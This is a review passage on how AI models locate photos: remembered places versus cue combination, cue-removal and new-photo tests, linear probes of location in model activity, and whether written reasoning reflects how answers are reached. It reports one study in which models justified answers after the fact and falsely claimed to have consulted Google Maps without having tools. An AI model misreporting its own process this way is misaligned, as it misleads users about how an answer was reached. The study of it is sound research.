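Baniecki and colleagues also show how much can be missed by scoring patches and words one at a time. They combined several pictures into one, paired it with a caption naming the objects, and measured how well each method linked the words to the right parts of the image. With four objects, Shapley values for single patches and words scored 0.37, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance, while a version that included interactions scored 0.86. The test covered links between words and patches, but the method also estimates interactions between two patches, which a search for substitute cues would need.

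The method used up to about two million similarity scores per explanation. That is feasible because CLIP processes images and captions separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions yield a million scores from 2,000 runs. A chat model would need a separate query for each combination.

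## Remembered places, knowledge of cues and reasoning from them

When an experimenter removes a cue and the model still gives the right answer, the model may have used another cue instead. It may also have recognised the street from its training data, in which case it didn't need any particular cue.

### Three ways to get the same photo right

A photo of a street corner in Valletta, the capital of Malta, might show a street sign that begins with "Triq", the Maltese word for street. It might also show cars driving on the left between flat-roofed limestone houses, and a statue of a Catholic saint.

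A model may recognise this corner because its training data included other pictures of it with the address. It may never have seen the corner but know that "Triq" means Malta. Or it may be unable to read the sign and combine the other three features, none of which is unique to Malta:

| | Malta | Cyprus | Sicily | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the left | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flat-roofed limestone houses | common | common | common | rare |
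| Catholic statues in the street | common | rare | common | common |

Bayes' rule describes how such weak cues add up. If the cues $c_i$ are independent within each place, the odds of Malta ($M$) against a rival ($R$) are

$$\frac{P(M\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(R\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}\prod_i\frac{P(c_i\mid M)}{P(c_i\mid R)}.$$

Removing a cue removes its factor. The traffic rules out Sicily, so without the cars the guess may move there, because Sicily is much larger than Malta and therefore has a higher starting probability. Removing the houses makes Ireland possible again, and removing the statue does the same for Cyprus.

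The three routes therefore predict different results:

| How the model gets it right | One cue removed | Several cues removed | One cue replaced by a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the place | Little change, whichever cue it is | Right until too little of the scene is left, then possibly far off | Usually the same answer |
| Relies on one cue | No change, unless it is that cue | A default guess if that cue is among them | Follows the false cue if it replaces that cue |
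| Combines weak cues | May move to the rival that the cue had ruled out | More and more rivals become possible | Moves to a place that fits the false cue and the rest |

If the experimenter removes the saint and rewrites the sign in Greek, a model that recognises the corner would still answer Valletta, and one that relies on the sign would answer Greece. A model that combines the cues would answer Cyprus, where Greek signs and left-hand traffic occur together. That answer would not prove reasoning, though, because the model could have learned that pair as a single pattern from many photos of Cyprus.

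Most published results fit more than one route. For example, when Xu and colleagues removed the cue that o3 had named, city accuracy fell only slightly. The model may have recognised most of the places, relied on a different cue, or had enough weak cues left. A large drop after several removals fits all three routes, since even a familiar street becomes unrecognisable once enough of it is gone. Tests with false place names are somewhat more informative. In the test by Li, Liu and colleagues, at most about a fifth of guesses landed within 50 km of the false place, so for most photos the models did not simply follow the name.

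Average accuracy also does not separate the routes. A 10-point drop could mean that one cue decided the answer in 10 photos out of 100, or that removing it slightly weakened the evidence in all 100. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting both the number of wrong guesses and their locations.

### New photos of familiar places

Testing photos that the model can't have seen is a more direct way to look for memory. The Los Angeles experiment could not do this because more than half of its test photos shared their coordinates with a training photo. Wang and colleagues took 270 new photos in Seoul and compared the results with those for KoreaGEO's 270 Street View images of the city. Both sets followed the same rules for choosing types of place. The table shows the percentage of photos located within each distance, first for Street View and then for the new photos.

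| Model | 100 m | 1 km | 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.2 → 4.8 | 23.3 → 28.1 | 77.8 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3 → 11.1 | 28.5 → 23.7 | 77.8 → 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 → 7.4 | 20.7 → 20.4 | 82.6 → 98.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 → 5.2 | 14.1 → 15.2 | 85.2 → 94.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9 → 2.6 | 16.7 → 14.4 | 87.8 → 95.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.0 → 3.3 | 13.0 → 8.1 | 94.1 → 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.3 → 5.6 | 11.9 → 12.6 | 96.7 → 98.5 |

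Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's drop at 1 km may come from earlier exposure to Street View or greater familiarity with it. The evidence is weak. Gemini located 13 fewer of the new photos, but GPT-4o mini also located 13 fewer, and o3 located 13 more. A gap as large as Gemini's would occur by chance about one time in five. Remembered images should also help most at 100 metres, where Gemini did slightly better on the new photos.

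The results at 20 km are even weaker evidence about memory, because nearly all of Seoul lies within 20 km of its centre. A model that always answered "Seoul" would score close to 100%. This explains how GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models, could come first on the Street View images. Wang and colleagues measured how concentrated each model's guesses were across the whole Korean collection, using the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of guesses that name city $i$. Guesses spread evenly over $2^H$ cities would have the same entropy, and $2^H$ is about 5 for GPT-4.1 nano and 33 for Gemini.

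The new photos were also sharper, with clearer text and more prominent subjects, which could have offset any benefit from memory on Street View. If memory adds $m$ points to accuracy on Street View and better quality adds $q$ points on the new photos, the observed change is $q-m$. Averaged over the seven models, this change was −0.8 points at 1 km. That is consistent with neither having an effect, but also with a 10-point benefit from memory and a 9.2-point benefit from quality. Taking the new photos from the same spots and angles as the Street View images, and reducing them to the same resolution, would remove much of this uncertainty.

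Li, Yu and colleagues tested IMAGEO-Bench's ten models on 220 private photos, and all ten did better on them than on the public street scenes. City accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.8% for o3 and from 44.1% to 58.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the models did not need to have seen a particular image to locate it. But the comparison can't show how much memory helped with the public photos, because the private photos were probably easier. Even Llama 3.2 11B, one of the weakest models, went from 66.7% to 89.4% at naming the country.

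The two sets also differed a lot in content. According to Gemini's labels, three quarters of the public scenes mainly showed a street, but only 33 of the private photos did. (The labels for the private set add up to 270 photos, not 220, and Li, Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.) People tend to photograph things that catch their eye, which are often easier to locate than a random stretch of road.

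A new photo can also show a place the model already knows. Gemini's median error on the private photos was 0.7 km, which is hard to reach with regional cues such as trees and road markings. Gemini probably read names or recognised places from other people's pictures. Bellingcat's unpublished photos likewise rule out memory of the image but not of the place. Photos of newly built streets, or of places with hardly any pictures online, would test memory of the place more directly.

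### Supplying a cue in words

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a caption to each photo. For each image, the model o3 wrote two Korean captions in the style of social media posts. One could describe the mood or mention "a subway station" but could not name a place, while the other had to name the place.

LLaMA 3.2 90B located 28.08% of the photos to within 20 km from the image alone and 82.73% with the revealing captions. For o3, accuracy rose from 38.24% to 96.48%. The vague captions made little difference to LLaMA (29.40%) but raised o3's accuracy to 44.63%.

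Removing a sign from a photo tests whether the sign influenced the model's answer. To test whether the model knows what the sign implies, experimenters can state its content in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to find or read it. If removing a street name doesn't make the answer worse but stating it in the prompt makes the answer much better, the model knows where the street is but probably failed to read the sign. If stating the name doesn't help either, the model may not know the street at all.

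The Korean captions don't allow this comparison, because the place name may not have been visible in the photo. They mostly test whether models know where named places are. That knowledge is imprecise. Even with the revealing caption, o3 placed only 46.48% of the photos within 1 km and LLaMA only 15.60%, though some captions may have named only a district. Still, a model could recognise a building and guess a location more than 1 km away because it doesn't know the building's coordinates.

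A better experiment would test four conditions, with a sign visible or hidden and described in the prompt or not. If describing the visible sign improves the answer, the model had overlooked or misread it. If describing the hidden sign restores the original answer, the model can use the information without seeing the sign.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, gave models a different kind of verbal cue, a true but imprecise hint such as "I took this photo near X", where X was 0.5 to 6 km from the true location. They tested five models on 109 sites in 30 cities and divided the error of each guess by the distance between X and the true location. A model that simply repeated the hint would score 1. The median ratio was 1.00 for images too unclear to help and between 0.24 and 0.69, depending on the model, for clear ones.

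The models therefore used the picture when they could, but they were not good at judging the hint. The rates at which they repeated well-known and obscure reference points differed by only 1.5 points, and one of the five models was less accurate with a true hint than without one.

### Written descriptions and invented cues

Giving a model only a written list of cues would remove most of the visual detail it needs to recognise a place. *What Words Keep of a Place* (Abu Lehyeh, Jung and Wshah, 2026) reports a similar experiment, although the task was to match street panoramas to satellite pictures, not to name a location. An open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-30B, described the roads, layout and distinctive objects in each picture, then compared the descriptions without seeing the pictures.

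The model picked the correct satellite picture from ten neighbouring ones 21.0% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. A simple method that counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 20.0%. In a smaller test, descriptions of the roads alone worked nearly as well as full descriptions (17.5% against 20.8%), so written descriptions do keep some of the useful information.

The researchers then tested Qwen on 591 panoramas that a trained image matcher had got wrong. Qwen chose the right match 23.5% of the time when given only the pictures, 10.7% when given only the descriptions, and 11.0% when given both. Extra text can apparently distract a model from visual evidence it would otherwise use, which is a risk for experiments that add a verbal cue to a photo.

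A model may locate a photo less accurately from a list of cues than from the photo itself because the list leaves out details such as the exact shade of a roof or the shape of a kerb, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model had recognised the place. Good performance from the list would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the model did not need to recognise the place. The 861 clues that Qian and colleagues collected from human explanations, minus any that give away the answer, would be a good starting point for such a list.

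Invented cues could separate reasoning from stored knowledge more clearly. An experimenter could tell the model that violet kerbs exist only in Malta and Cyprus, and triangular bus stops only in Malta and Sicily, then show it a photo with both and few other clues. The model can't have learned either rule in training, so it has to combine them to reach Malta. Success would show that the model can reason from cues, but not that it normally does so on real photos.

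### Location information inside the models

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for location information in the models' internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict latitude and longitude from the numbers at one layer of a model. If $A$ contains those numbers for many images and $Y$ the true coordinates, the probe's weights $W$ minimise

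$$\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large weights. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always giving the average location.

For the best models, $R^2$ reached about 0.8 on streets and landmarks, but no model exceeded 0.2 on close-ups of objects. Even the high scores correspond to fairly coarse information. Among five models with reported distances, the lowest median error on landmarks was 963 km. A probe like this can show that a model distinguishes Portugal from Poland, but not that it recognises a street corner.

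Models trained on images with captions did better than models trained on images alone. Using the same collection of images, a model trained with captions scored 0.70 on landmarks, and an image-only model scored 0.26. Both had 300 million parameters, but the model trained with captions had also trained for more than six times as many steps, so captions may not explain the whole gap. But even an image-only model with 7 billion parameters scored only 0.56.

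Captions could help a model remember particular places as well as learn regional cues. Locatelli and colleagues checked for memorised captions by excluding images whose captions contained coordinates or a country name, and $R^2$ fell by at most 0.025. The check is narrow because it would keep an image whose caption included "Paris" but not "France", and the models may have learned about the same places from other pictures.

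One result fits the idea that different cues contribute to a common estimate of location. In the larger version of CLIP, the probe weights for different kinds of image, such as streets, food and people, had an average correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.59 for longitude. A model that stored separate lists of facts about food and streets would not need a shared code for location. A shared code would make it easier to combine cues, but it would also be useful to a model that used only one cue.

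Probes can find information that a model contains but doesn't use. To test whether a model uses its location information, Locatelli and colleagues replaced the internal numbers most related to location with those from a photo of another landmark. In one case, the model then described "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". But at best, 11% of 208 swaps changed the location while keeping the landmark's name, compared with 6% when the researchers swapped the same share of randomly chosen numbers. Most of the other swaps garbled the text or lost the name. The model may store a famous landmark's identity and location together, or the method may be too crude to separate them.

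None of this shows whether a model can handle regions missing from its training. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this without photos, by training language models to describe places in Los Angeles and London from their location while leaving out whole parts of each city. Writing the coordinates as text worked best for places in the training data, but a numerical code designed to preserve distances did better than text in the missing areas. Good recall of known places was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Photo geolocation tests could leave out whole regions in the same way.

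### Mostly stored knowledge, or mostly reasoning?

Every account of photo geolocation requires stored knowledge, because a model can't infer a location from left-hand traffic and limestone houses together unless it has learned where each occurs. The accounts differ on how much combining such cues adds to that knowledge.

CLIP is good evidence that stored knowledge is important. It writes no reasoning, yet its fully adapted version chose the right area of Los Angeles for 82% of the photos, many of them from familiar spots. A model can also combine cues without reasoning in steps, because taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum, and a network can add up scores in a single pass.

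Chat models often write explanations that don't seem to be the source of their answers. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to name the place first and justify it afterwards. Some claimed to have checked Google Maps, although they had no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the orange reflector on a Czech roadside post as proof that the post was in Germany, although several countries use such reflectors.

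Talreja and colleagues also gave a language model the correct location but no photo, and asked it to invent the reasoning. These explanations scored 18 out of 100 when compared with the best expert's reasons. Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL, which did see the photos, scored only 24 and 22. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44, and the human experts averaged 57 when compared with one another. Evidently, a model can produce much of a plausible explanation from knowing the answer. But a poor explanation doesn't rule out reasoning, since a model may combine cues without describing the process accurately.

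Supporters of the reasoning view can cite photos in which no single cue is enough. *LocationAgent* (2026) describes geolocation as a search for the place that best fits all the evidence, and argues that reasoning from a model's memory alone is insufficient. Its system checks the evidence separately. *Learning to Wander* (2026) lets models move through a scene as they reason, and reports more precise locations in tests on 19 models. Because these systems also gather more evidence, their results don't show how much reasoning contributes when a model sees a single photo.

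Wu and colleagues provide better evidence. They warned the models about altered photos, which slightly improved accuracy. The photos were the same with and without the warning, so the models must have used some of the cues differently. However, a similar warning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test by Li, Liu and colleagues.

A fairer test would give the same photos to one model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Some photos would contain one decisive cue, and others only weak cues that together indicate one place. If written reasoning mainly helps the model combine evidence, it should improve accuracy more on the photos with only weak cues. An equal gain on both would suggest that reasoning helps in some other way, such as giving the model more chances to notice a cue.
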